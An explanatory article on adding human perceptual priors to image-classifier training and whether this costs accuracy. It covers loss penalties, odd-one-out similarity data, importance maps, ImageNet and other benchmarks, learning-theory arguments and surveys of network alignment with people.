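# Building human perception into the training of image classifiers, and what it costs in accuracy

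## What it means to train a network with a human perceptual prior

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows, such as "pier" or "goldfinch". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn to do this from large numbers of labelled photographs. The labels give the right answer but not how to reach it, so a network may identify an animal correctly by background colour or surface texture, where a person would go by its shape.

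A perceptual prior is an assumption about how people see that researchers build into a network before or during training, such as that objects have parts or that an animal's face matters more than the grass behind it. Researchers hope that people will find such a network easier to understand and its mistakes less surprising. Vision scientists have a further reason to use these priors, because they use networks as models of human visual processing. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) traces much of the effort to build in features of human vision to that use. The usual worry is that a prior will reduce accuracy, since every restriction rules out some solutions and the most accurate one may be among them.

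### How a classifier learns

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a deep neural network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer of units combines the numbers from the layer before it. Most of the network, called the backbone, turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features. A small classifier on top turns the features into one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

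Before training, a network's weights are usually random and its answers worthless. To improve them, the training program measures how wrong they are using a loss, or training objective, which *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, defines as a function that scores a model's outputs or compares them with target answers. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If a network assigns "pier" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph of a pier, the loss is 0.36. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. For each batch of pictures, the program uses calculus to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Researchers then test the network on pictures not used in training. Its top-1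 accuracy is the share of these pictures for which its highest-scoring class is correct.

A network with millions of weights can fit its training pictures in many different ways, and some of them work badly on new pictures. A regulariser is a term in the loss that favours some solutions over others, whatever the class labels say. Kang, in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, defines regularisation by its purpose: it is any change to a learning algorithm meant to reduce its error on new data but not its error in training. One common regulariser penalises large weights. A perceptual prior can take the same form:

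L = L_task + λ · L_prior

L_task is the ordinary classification loss. L_prior grows as the network departs from some fact about human vision, and λ (lambda), which is zero or larger, sets the weight of L_prior.

A toy case shows what λ does. Let a single number w stand for the share of a network's decision that rests on the background. Backgrounds help a good deal in the training photographs, since ducks tend to sit on water, and the task loss is smallest at w = 0.6. People rely on the background much less, say w = 0.1. With squared distances for both losses, the total is

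L = (w − 0.6)² + λ(w − 0.1)²

and its minimum lies at w = (0.6 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ).

| λ | Best w | Task loss | Prior loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |

As λ grows, the solution moves from the task's optimum towards the human value, and the task loss on the training photographs rises. But accuracy on new photographs does not necessarily fall. If the test photographs show ducks on lawns, the network at w = 0.2 may well be more accurate than the one at w = 0.6. We therefore cannot determine from the formula alone how a prior will affect accuracy on new photographs.

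Real training objectives have much the same form. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that adds up cross-entropy, a penalty on large weights, and a penalty for relying on different image regions than people do.

### Where a prior enters and what it contains

Researchers can add a human perceptual prior through the loss, the architecture (how units connect), the labels, the training images or the initial weights. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2021) used the architecture in *Human-Understandable Decision Making for Visual Recognition*, giving each part of an object its own small network and combining the results by weight. Mehta (2026) used the labels in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, training networks to distinguish as few as eight broad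 categories. Researchers can change the training images by, for example, altering the textures of objects so that shape becomes the more reliable clue. They can also start a new task with the weights of a network that earlier training has brought closer to human judgements, such as one of the AligNet models that Lampinen and Greff (2025) present in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*.

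The human knowledge built into training also varies. People divide an object into parts, such as beak, wing and tail, and recognise the whole from them. They rely on some regions of a picture far more than on others. They judge some things more alike than others, and see similarities between different kinds of object, such as a car and an aeroplane. They also rely on shape, whereas many networks rely on texture. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reviews this difference.

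### Measuring judged similarity: the odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models that Lampinen and Greff discuss pick the cat, because their features give more weight to background colour and texture.

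The main collection of such answers uses THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The first release held 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses a later release of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. The task has an advantage over ratings from, say, one to seven because it doesn't require people to use a scale in the same way.

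A network represents each picture as a list of features, which is a direction in a space with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar the two pictures are to the network. Of the three pictures in a triplet, the two with the highest cosine are paired, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which a person picked the same picture. Guessing gives an accuracy of one third. The highest achievable score is far below 100% because people disagree with each other. The collectors of the data estimated it at 67.22%, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

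To use these answers in training, a researcher needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the softmax again. The probability that pictures a and b form the closest pair is

p(a,b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_12) + exp(S_13) + exp(S_23)]

where S_ab is the similarity of a and b. Suppose that the similarity is 0.8 for tapir and sheep, 0.3 for tapir and cake, and 0.2 for sheep and cake. The probability that the cake is the odd one out is then 0.46, and minus its logarithm, 0.77, can serve as L_prior for this triplet.

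The measure has limits. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity has no single definition, and that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected geometric accounts of it in 1977 because human judgements depend on context and on the order of comparison. A cosine is the same whichever item comes first. The features that agree best with people also depend on the test. They come from the last layers for the odd-one-out task, but from the middle layers of small networks when people compare a picture with a distorted copy of itself. Human alignment, the closeness of a network's behaviour or features to those of people, therefore means little without a named measure.

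### Measuring which regions count: importance maps

An importance map shows how much each region of a picture contributes to a decision. Fel and colleagues drew their human maps from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. One player marks the regions that matter for recognising the object, and these gradually appear on a blank canvas while a partner tries to name the object as early as possible. In ClickMe the partner is a neural network, which made it feasible to collect maps for 196,499 pictures. Each pixel's value in a map is the probability that a player clicked there.

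The simplest map for a network comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their starting point is a classifier so simple that its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the picture, w the list of pixel weights and b a constant. In that case the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular picture I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

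w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

A gradient saliency map is based on the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for colour pictures, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Because the gradient describes tiny changes, the effect of removing a whole region can be quite different from what the map suggests.

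To compare the two kinds of map, Fel and colleagues rank the pixels in each by importance, correlate the rankings, and divide the result by the correlation between two groups of people (0.66). A network that scored 100% would agree with people as closely as the two groups agree with each other.

### Accuracy, human alignment and interpretability

A network that recognises objects well may not see them as people do, and even if it does, people may not be able to understand it.

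Accurate networks are often poorly aligned with human perception. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues examined, named 85.8% of test pictures correctly, but its importance maps were only 22% aligned with human ones. BagNet33 had the same alignment and was only 63% accurate. On the odd-one-out task, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and alignment across their networks (0.099, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none).

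The networks trained on a few broad categories agreed with human similarity judgements more closely than any other model Mehta evaluated, including leading large ones. But a classifier with eight categories cannot distinguish a whippet from a greyhound.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a network responds to or why it made a decision. A classifier can also be interpretable without being accurate or seeing as people do. For example, a classifier could have a single rule that answers "frog" if more than half of the picture is green and "pier" otherwise. Anyone could fully understand this rule, but it would be wrong about nearly everything and would not resemble human vision.

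*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured interpretability with 377 people and found a similar but less stark separation in real networks. Participants studied examples of what activates a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture or described it in words. An ordinary network trained on labels scored 86 on the clicking test, where 50 is chance. DINOv2, a more accurate network that learned without labels, scored 71. Across six networks, interpretability had no significant correlation with accuracy or with how far the network relied on the same regions as people. It did correlate with how closely the network agreed with people about broad similarity in the THINGS data (0.84 for the clicking test). With six networks, only a very strong correlation can reach significance, so a moderate link to accuracy in either direction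 remains possible. Individual cases like DINOv2 are stronger evidence that a more accurate network can be less interpretable. Participants were also most confident when describing DINOv2's features, despite its low scores, which is a good reason to test people's understanding and not just ask them whether they understand.

### Explanations built in and explanations added later

The gradient map is a post-hoc explanation because a separate method produces it for a trained model. A model is interpretable by design if its own computation supplies the explanation, as when a classifier scores each part of a bird separately and adds up the scores.

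Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the second approach. Her main argument concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Rudin also shows a picture of a husky with two importance maps, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

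Building the explanation into the model removes the gap between the two, but does not guarantee that people understand the result. For example, "the beak contributed 40% of the score" can describe the last step exactly while the features that produce the beak score remain as obscure as those in any other deep network.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few public image collections. The most important is the version of ImageNet that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, each with a single label. The classes include 120 dog breeds, so a high score requires distinctions that many people cannot make.

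Its labels are also less reliable than researchers long assumed. The dataset's creators checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set with trained annotators and revised class definitions, and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class. The new labels raise the accuracy of conventionally trained networks by up to 1.2 points, partly because any of several valid answers now counts as correct. A half-point difference between two networks on the old labels is therefore weak evidence that a prior helps or hurts.

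*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) introduced CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It suits research on parts because annotators marked the locations of 15 parts, such as the beak, and labeled 312 yes-or-no attributes. Caltech warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, as many are, may already have been trained on some of the test images.

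FER-2013 consists of 35,887 greyscale images of faces, each 48 by 48 pixels, in seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The classes are very uneven in size, with 8,989 happy faces and 547 disgusted ones. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, estimated human accuracy at about 65%, give or take five points, from small-scale experiments. The winner of the original contest reached 71.2%. The labels began as search terms for emotions, and human labellers then checked them, so a network that beats people here is better at reproducing those labels but may not be better at reading faces.

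### What a trade-off would look like

Each network can be plotted as a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and human alignment on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of networks that no other network beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. In the survey by Fel and colleagues, ConvNeXt is on the frontier because no network was more accurate, and DenseNet121 is on it because no network exceeded its 38% alignment. BagNet33 is not on the frontier because ConvNeXt is equally aligned and 23 points more accurate.

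A trade-off means that the frontier slopes downwards, so that among the best networks available, more of one quality comes only with less of the other. The frontier describes only the networks that people have built so far, and a new training method may produce one beyond it. The slope also doesn't show what causes the trade-off. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that comparisons typically involve models that differ in objective, architecture, training data and scale all at once. A better test of a prior changes only λ, so that any loss of accuracy can be attributed to the prior.

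The same plot can have interpretability on the vertical axis if someone has measured it. Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which interpretability falls smoothly as accuracy rises. The chart has no units on either axis and is not based on data.

The next sections cover theory on whether a constraint must reduce accuracy, then surveys of existing networks, training experiments, benchmark comparisons, and studies with people.

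## Theory: must a constraint that helps people cost accuracy?

The argument that it must is short. Let H be the set of all classifiers that a network could become under some setting of its weights. Some of these are interpretable, or rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and H_I is the set of those. Every member of H_I is also in H, so

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

Requiring a classifier to be interpretable can raise the lowest achievable error or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) makes this argument without defining interpretability, since researchers disagree about what it means. The paper assumes only that someone can sort classifiers into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data. The interpretable set, H_I, might contain all decision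 trees below a certain depth, or all image classifiers whose importance maps look sensible to a group of annotators.

The inequality is correct, but it concerns the best classifier in each set. Training uses only a limited number of pictures and usually produces a different classifier.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained classifier's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best classifier in the allowed set, and estimation error, which is the additional error from training on a limited number of pictures. Restricting the set cannot lower approximation error, but it often lowers estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer classifiers that fit the training pictures by luck.

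Suppose the best unrestricted bird classifier has an error of 5%, and the best one restricted to the beak, wings and tail has an error of 8%, because a few species differ only in leg colour. In learning theory, estimation error is commonly taken to be around √(C/m), where m is the number of training pictures and C is the capacity of the set of classifiers, roughly the number of pictures it could fit whatever their labels. If C is 16 without the restriction and 4 with it, the total errors are 0.05 + 4/√m and 0.08 + 2/√m.

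| Training pictures | Error, unrestricted | Error, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25% | 18% |
| 2,500 | 13% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | 8.2% |

The same restriction improves accuracy by seven points with 400 pictures and reduces it by almost three with a million. The restricted and unrestricted classifiers are equally accurate at about 4,400 pictures. If the restricted classifier could also reach 5% error, it would be more accurate at every size, though its lead would shrink as pictures were added. If the restriction left capacity unchanged, the restricted classifier would be three points less accurate at every size.

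The formula gives only an upper limit on estimation error, up to a constant. When the larger set contains a nearly perfect classifier, estimation error can fall as fast as C/m, so the unrestricted network overtakes sooner. The usual measures of capacity also work badly for deep networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that they penalise a set of models for being able to fit random labels, although deep networks with this ability can still perform well on new data. The example therefore shows which way the two errors move, but it cannot be used to predict where the lines cross for a real network.

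A restriction can also make a good classifier harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. People can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can learn it in this form unless all problems in NP, a class that includes many hard problems, have fast randomised solutions. An algorithm can easily learn the same rule when it is written as a long list of three-way alternatives, but with ten inputs there are 8,000 possible alternatives, and hardly anyone could read the result. The two forms classify everything identically, but the readable one takes more computing time to learn.

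### Scarce pictures and changed conditions

If this account is right, human priors should help most when there are few training pictures. Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers gives a rough check on real photographs, although the convolutional prior concerns pictures in general, not human vision. Convolutional networks apply the same pattern detectors at every position, each to a small neighbourhood of pixels. Vision transformers do not have this restriction and compare patches from anywhere in the picture. *Towards Flexible Inductive Bias via Progressive Reparameterization Scheduling* (2022) reports the top-1 accuracy of several small networks trained on different shares of ImageNet. They include ResNet-18, which is convolutional, DeiT-Ti, which is a plain transformer, and ConViT-Ti, which is a transformer with a bias towards convolution that training can undo.

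| Share of training pictures | ResNet-18 (hard prior) | ConViT-Ti (soft prior) | DeiT-Ti (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 24.8% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| 50% | 66.4% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 100% | 69.5% | 73.1% | 72.2% |

ResNet-18 is almost 14 points more accurate than DeiT-Ti when trained on a tenth of the pictures, but nearly three points less accurate when trained on all of them. The comparison is imperfect because ResNet-18 has more than twice as many weights and all the networks used DeiT's training recipe. Still, the pattern matches the bird example. A more direct test of a human prior is how well the AligNet models do with one labelled picture per class, which belongs with the experiments on similarity.

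*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyses constraints on a model's explanations, such as its gradient map. Its limit on the error has the same two parts: the error of the best classifier that meets the constraint, and a term that grows with the richness of the set of classifiers that meet it. In the simplest case, the classifier is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its gradient map is its list of weights. With 100 inputs, requiring that list to point within 5.7 degrees of a reference direction shrinks the richness term to about 23% of its unconstrained size. Training then needs about a nineteenth as many labelled examples to bring that term down to any given value. The calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of photographs. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that too strict a tolerance may exclude every good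 classifier.

When the test pictures come from a different source than the training pictures, a prior can help however many training pictures there are. Suppose the background identifies the animal in 95% of the training photographs but only 50% of the new ones, while shape identifies it in 90% of both. A network free to use either will learn to rely on the background, and more training photographs make this more certain. It then gets half of the new photographs right, while a network restricted to shape gets 90%. More photographs from the original source don't close this gap, although they do reduce the advantage a prior has when data are scarce. The benefit depends on people being right about which features stay reliable. If the new photographs were silhouettes of closely related species, a preference for shape might not help at all.

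### Soft penalties and hard constraints

A hard constraint rules out some classifiers, while a soft one, such as the penalty λ · L_prior, only makes them less favoured. Wilson argues that soft preferences are nearly always the better choice, and illustrates this by fitting three models to simulated data. The first is a quadratic, which represents the hard constraint, and the second is a 15th-order polynomial with no constraint. The third is the same polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x, so that it bends only as much as needed to fit the data. Averaged over 100 fits, the third model did at least as well as the other two at every training set size. Wilson also describes work by Finzi and colleagues in which a soft preference for symmetry often worked as well as building it in when the data were exactly symmetrical, and was much more accurate when the symmetry was only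 approximate.

ConViT-Ti supports this only in part. It beats the plain transformer when trained on 5% of ImageNet or more, including the full set, but falls far short of ResNet-18 when images are scarce. *ConViT* (2021) describes convolution as having a higher floor (better accuracy with little data) and a plain transformer as having a higher ceiling (better accuracy with plenty). On these figures, ConViT-Ti's soft prior improved on the plain transformer a little when data was plentiful, but recovered only a small part of convolution's advantage when data was scarce.

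An older result that Wilson relies on shows why a preference can help without ruling anything out. Give each classifier h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with all the weights adding up to one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training pictures and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a human prior raises the weight of a shape-based classifier from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed gap between training and test error shrinks from 19 points to 6. With a million pictures it shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.6, so the prior matters less. Classifiers that the prior disfavours keep some weight, and enough data can still justify choosing one of them.

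A wrong prior increases approximation error if it is imposed as a hard constraint. The restricted bird classifier has three extra points of approximation error no matter how many pictures it is trained on, although a reduction in estimation error may outweigh them when pictures are few.

A soft penalty lets the data outweigh the prior only if its weight, λ, shrinks as photographs accumulate, because the task loss is an average over them. In the earlier example of ducks on water, a fixed λ of 1 leads the network to rest 35% of its decision on the background, however many photographs there are. If λ is instead 1,000 divided by the number of photographs, the share is 35% with 1,000 photographs and 59.5% with 100,000, close to the 60% that suits the task best.

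### Are there usually interpretable models among the accurate ones?

In the long run, the accuracy lost to a constraint depends on the gap between the best model in H and the best in H_I. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Rudin thinks this is uncommon and calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. The argument builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that a finite set of data usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which he called the Rashomon effect. If the set of accurate models is large and varied, Rudin reasons, it probably contains an interpretable one.

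Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose training loss is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest:

Rashomon set = { f in H : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in H that belong to the Rashomon set. For example, a collection might have 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best on new data. If 526 models are picked at random to serve as the "simple" ones, then with at least 99% probability, the best of the 526 on the training data has an error bound close to the lowest error in the collection.

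As Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, interpretable models are not drawn at random, and they could all lie among the inaccurate 99%. The proof for more realistic cases requires a smooth loss, a large Rashomon set, and a simple class that contains a close approximation to every complex model. No one can check directly which models are nearly best on new data, but Semenova and colleagues suggest that the Rashomon set is probably large if several quite different algorithms score about the same. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds noisy data as another reason to expect simple models to do well.

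Rudin's examples are persuasive for tables of data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results led to larger gains because they helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

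Even on tabular data, results are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which the best opaque method beat the main transparent one by a little under 5% on average. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) took the ten most predictive columns in each of two tables, kept the five that people rated easiest to understand, and still classified well using only those five. They have yet to test whether people understand the resulting explanations better.

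Nearly all of this evidence concerns data whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. Semenova and colleagues used decision trees and polynomials on 52 standard datasets, and the noise study used decision trees and linear models on 19. A single pixel has no such meaning, so an interpretable image classifier must first construct meaningful features, such as beaks and wings. Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference for images and sound, so the indirect sign of a large Rashomon set is missing there. The set may still be large within the family of deep networks, but the tabular results can't establish that. Rudin's own example from vision is a network that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, and its accuracy has to be judged from the benchmark comparisons.

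If one of the classifiers with the lowest possible task loss also has zero prior loss, it minimises L_task + λ · L_prior for every λ. The penalty λ · L_prior then only selects among classifiers with equally low task loss, so it does not raise that loss, at least on the training pictures.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further than Rudin and call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They imagine a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, such as "round" and "small", and limited time to reason. A model is interpretable to this user under three premises:

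- The model applies each concept as the user does. If the user judges one apple rounder than another, so does the model.
- The output depends only on the concepts. If an apple's roundness and size stay the same, changing the background makes no difference.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow, for example as a weighted sum and not as a rule with a thousand conditions.

They derive a mathematical condition from each premise, and use the condition to derive both a penalty for the loss and a network design. In their tests on small artificial problems, a penalty tied the output to the concepts only around the point where they applied it, while building the condition into the architecture tied the output to the concepts everywhere.

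Barbiero and colleagues accept that a model of this kind loses information:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

I(Y; ·) stands for information about the correct answer Y, and Z, C and Ŷ are the input, the concepts and the prediction. If two birds differ only in a feature for which the vocabulary has no word, no combination of the concepts will tell them apart. The proposed remedy is a residual, a second component r that sees the whole input and supplies what the concepts missed. In its simplest form,

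f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

where F is the interpretable part. Training keeps the two apart, so that F learns exactly what it would have learned alone and anyone can recover it by switching r off. A further condition is that changing a concept should shift the prediction of the full model by as much as it shifts the prediction of F.

With a flexible enough residual, the full model can represent any function that an opaque network can. But the second premise then holds for F and not for f. A background change that doesn't affect any of the concepts can still change the output through r. The user understands one part of an accurate model, and how useful that is depends on how much of the accuracy comes from that part.

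In their main experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories with 623 concepts, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A concept bottleneck, which predicts from the concepts alone, had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding the isolated residual closed most of the gap, but this improvement depended on the residual, since switching it off brought perplexity back to about the level of the bottleneck. In their abstract, Barbiero and colleagues describe the performance as matching that of equivalent opaque models, although some of the gap remained. The model with the residual was also larger, at 6.0 million parameters against 4.2 million. People still had some control over its output, as changing a concept had about twice as much effect on the next word as in a model whose residual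 was unconstrained.

Even full expressivity, the ability to represent any function, wouldn't guarantee accuracy. It removes the extra approximation error, but not estimation error or the error from training that fails to find the best weights. Wilson's unpenalised 15th-order polynomial can represent every quadratic curve, yet it can still fit a handful of points worse than a quadratic does. Experiments would have to show whether an image classifier of this design is as accurate as an ordinary one trained on the same number of photographs, and Barbiero and colleagues did not test this. In their image experiments, they tested whether existing models could rank pictures of digits by how red they were.

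## Surveys of existing networks: do more accurate models see less like people?

In theory, networks could become either more or less like people as their accuracy improves. Researchers have tested dozens or hundreds of trained networks to see how accuracy relates to likeness to people in practice. The surveys disagree about the direction of the trend, mainly because they compare networks with people in different ways. The most accurate networks have become less like people in which regions of an image they use. Agreement with human similarity judgements hardly depends on accuracy. Whether more accurate networks make more humanlike errors depends on how badly the images are distorted.

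### Important regions and hurried decisions

Fel and colleagues tested 84 networks trained on ImageNet. Fifty were convolutional networks trained on no other images, and only ten were vision transformers. The researchers compared each network's gradient maps with the human importance maps from the games ClickMe and Clicktionary.

In ClickMe, an older convolutional network called VGG16 guesses the object, so players might learn to click whatever helps VGG16. In Clicktionary, both players are people. Clicktionary covers only 200 pictures, but its maps are more reliable. Fel and colleagues found the same trend with both sets of maps, so players adapting to VGG16 is unlikely to explain the trend.

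People marked little of the background. For animals they mostly chose parts of the face, and for other objects the parts that make them usable, such as the blade of a shovel. The networks used more of the surroundings. DenseNet121 aligned best with people, and among networks more accurate than it, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The alignment scores are adjusted for how far people agree with each other. Without that adjustment, DenseNet121's score of 38% corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.25, and ConvNeXt's 22% to about 0.15.

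As a simple control, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, strongest near the centre, and used it as the prediction for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people more closely than this fixed map did, which shows how low the networks' agreement was. Some of the difference between networks may come from how strongly each favours the centre.

Two observers can also rely on the same region and use it differently. To test this, Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people online to decide whether a picture showed an animal. The 200 pictures came from Clicktionary, and half showed animals. Participants saw between 1% and 100% of each object's important pixels against scrambled noise. Each picture stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds, and participants then had another 150 milliseconds to press a button. With so little time, people rely mostly on the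 first forward sweep of visual processing, the stage that today's networks resemble most.

The result is a curve showing how accuracy rises as more of the object appears. Fel and colleagues drew the same curve for each network, counting its answer as "animal" if the highest-scoring of its 1,000 classes was an animal. People in a hurry make mistakes even on complete pictures, so the researchers rescaled the curves and compared only how quickly they rise. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy again tended to be less like people. For example, an ordinary vision transformer made poorer use of a partly revealed object than people did.

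The most human-like network in this experiment was BagNet33, which classifies from small patches and is much less accurate than ConvNeXt. On the region measure, it scored far below DenseNet121. Both measures show the same trend, but they differ on which network is most human-like. The trend can be avoided, since four networks that Fel and colleagues retrained on human maps did not follow it.

Fel and colleagues review work that found a similar pattern in predictions of brain activity. For some years, networks that classified better also predicted activity in the visual cortex better, but recent large networks predict it worse than some older, less accurate ones.

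### Judged similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out agreement. They built a second set of triplets from the broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100, another image collection, to check whether this was because the odd-one-out task has little to do with classification. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on these triplets. Better classifiers are therefore better at picking out the image from a different category, but they do not agree more with people when the choice depends on something else.

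The survey also compared networks that differ in only one respect. ResNet-50 networks trained with different losses varied considerably in how well they agreed with people. Networks with different architectures but the same loss agreed with people about equally, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied considerably. Larger networks were usually more accurate, but they did not consistently agree better with people. The last two comparisons are good evidence against a general law that greater accuracy reduces agreement with people, because accuracy changed a good deal while agreement hardly changed.

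Training data mattered more. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on classification sets larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially better than those trained on ImageNet alone. Among the caption-trained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people less, but there was almost no such trade-off across all the networks surveyed.

Muttenthaler and colleagues confirmed their main findings on two smaller collections, in which 20 people each arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. They also found that networks represented food and animals well but objects connected with sport or royalty poorly. Such objects may look nothing alike, and people group them by their use or symbolism, which ImageNet labels do not indicate.

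Accurate networks do less well on a different kind of similarity, tested by showing people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies and asking which copy is closer to the original. In 2022 Kumar and colleagues found that the most accurate classifiers were not the best at predicting these choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues list that work among the studies whose results favour the middle layers of small networks. A plausible reason is that classifiers improve by learning to ignore changes that leave the class the same, such as blur or a slight shift in colour, while people comparing distorted copies have to notice those changes.

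### Errors on distorted pictures

A network and a person can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide. Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. Even if their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of pictures, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Error consistency removes this chance agreement:

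κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two are both right or both wrong on 80% of pictures, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. For comparison, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* gives a κ of about 0.39 for pairs of people on a benchmark of distorted pictures. A second measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on the pictures they both got wrong.

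Clear pictures produce few errors, so researchers blur the pictures, reduce their contrast or add noise. But a blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5 have nothing in common. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 65 such conditions on one scale by using human accuracy as the measure of difficulty. They convert accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculate

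difficulty score = (mean log-odds on distorted pictures − mean log-odds on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

If people average 95% on clear pictures and 80% on blurred ones, the log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of −3.1. The scores fell into four groups, which can be called clear, mildly distorted, severely distorted and unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues left out the unrecognisable group when comparing networks, because people were only guessing and had no shared pattern of errors for a network to match.

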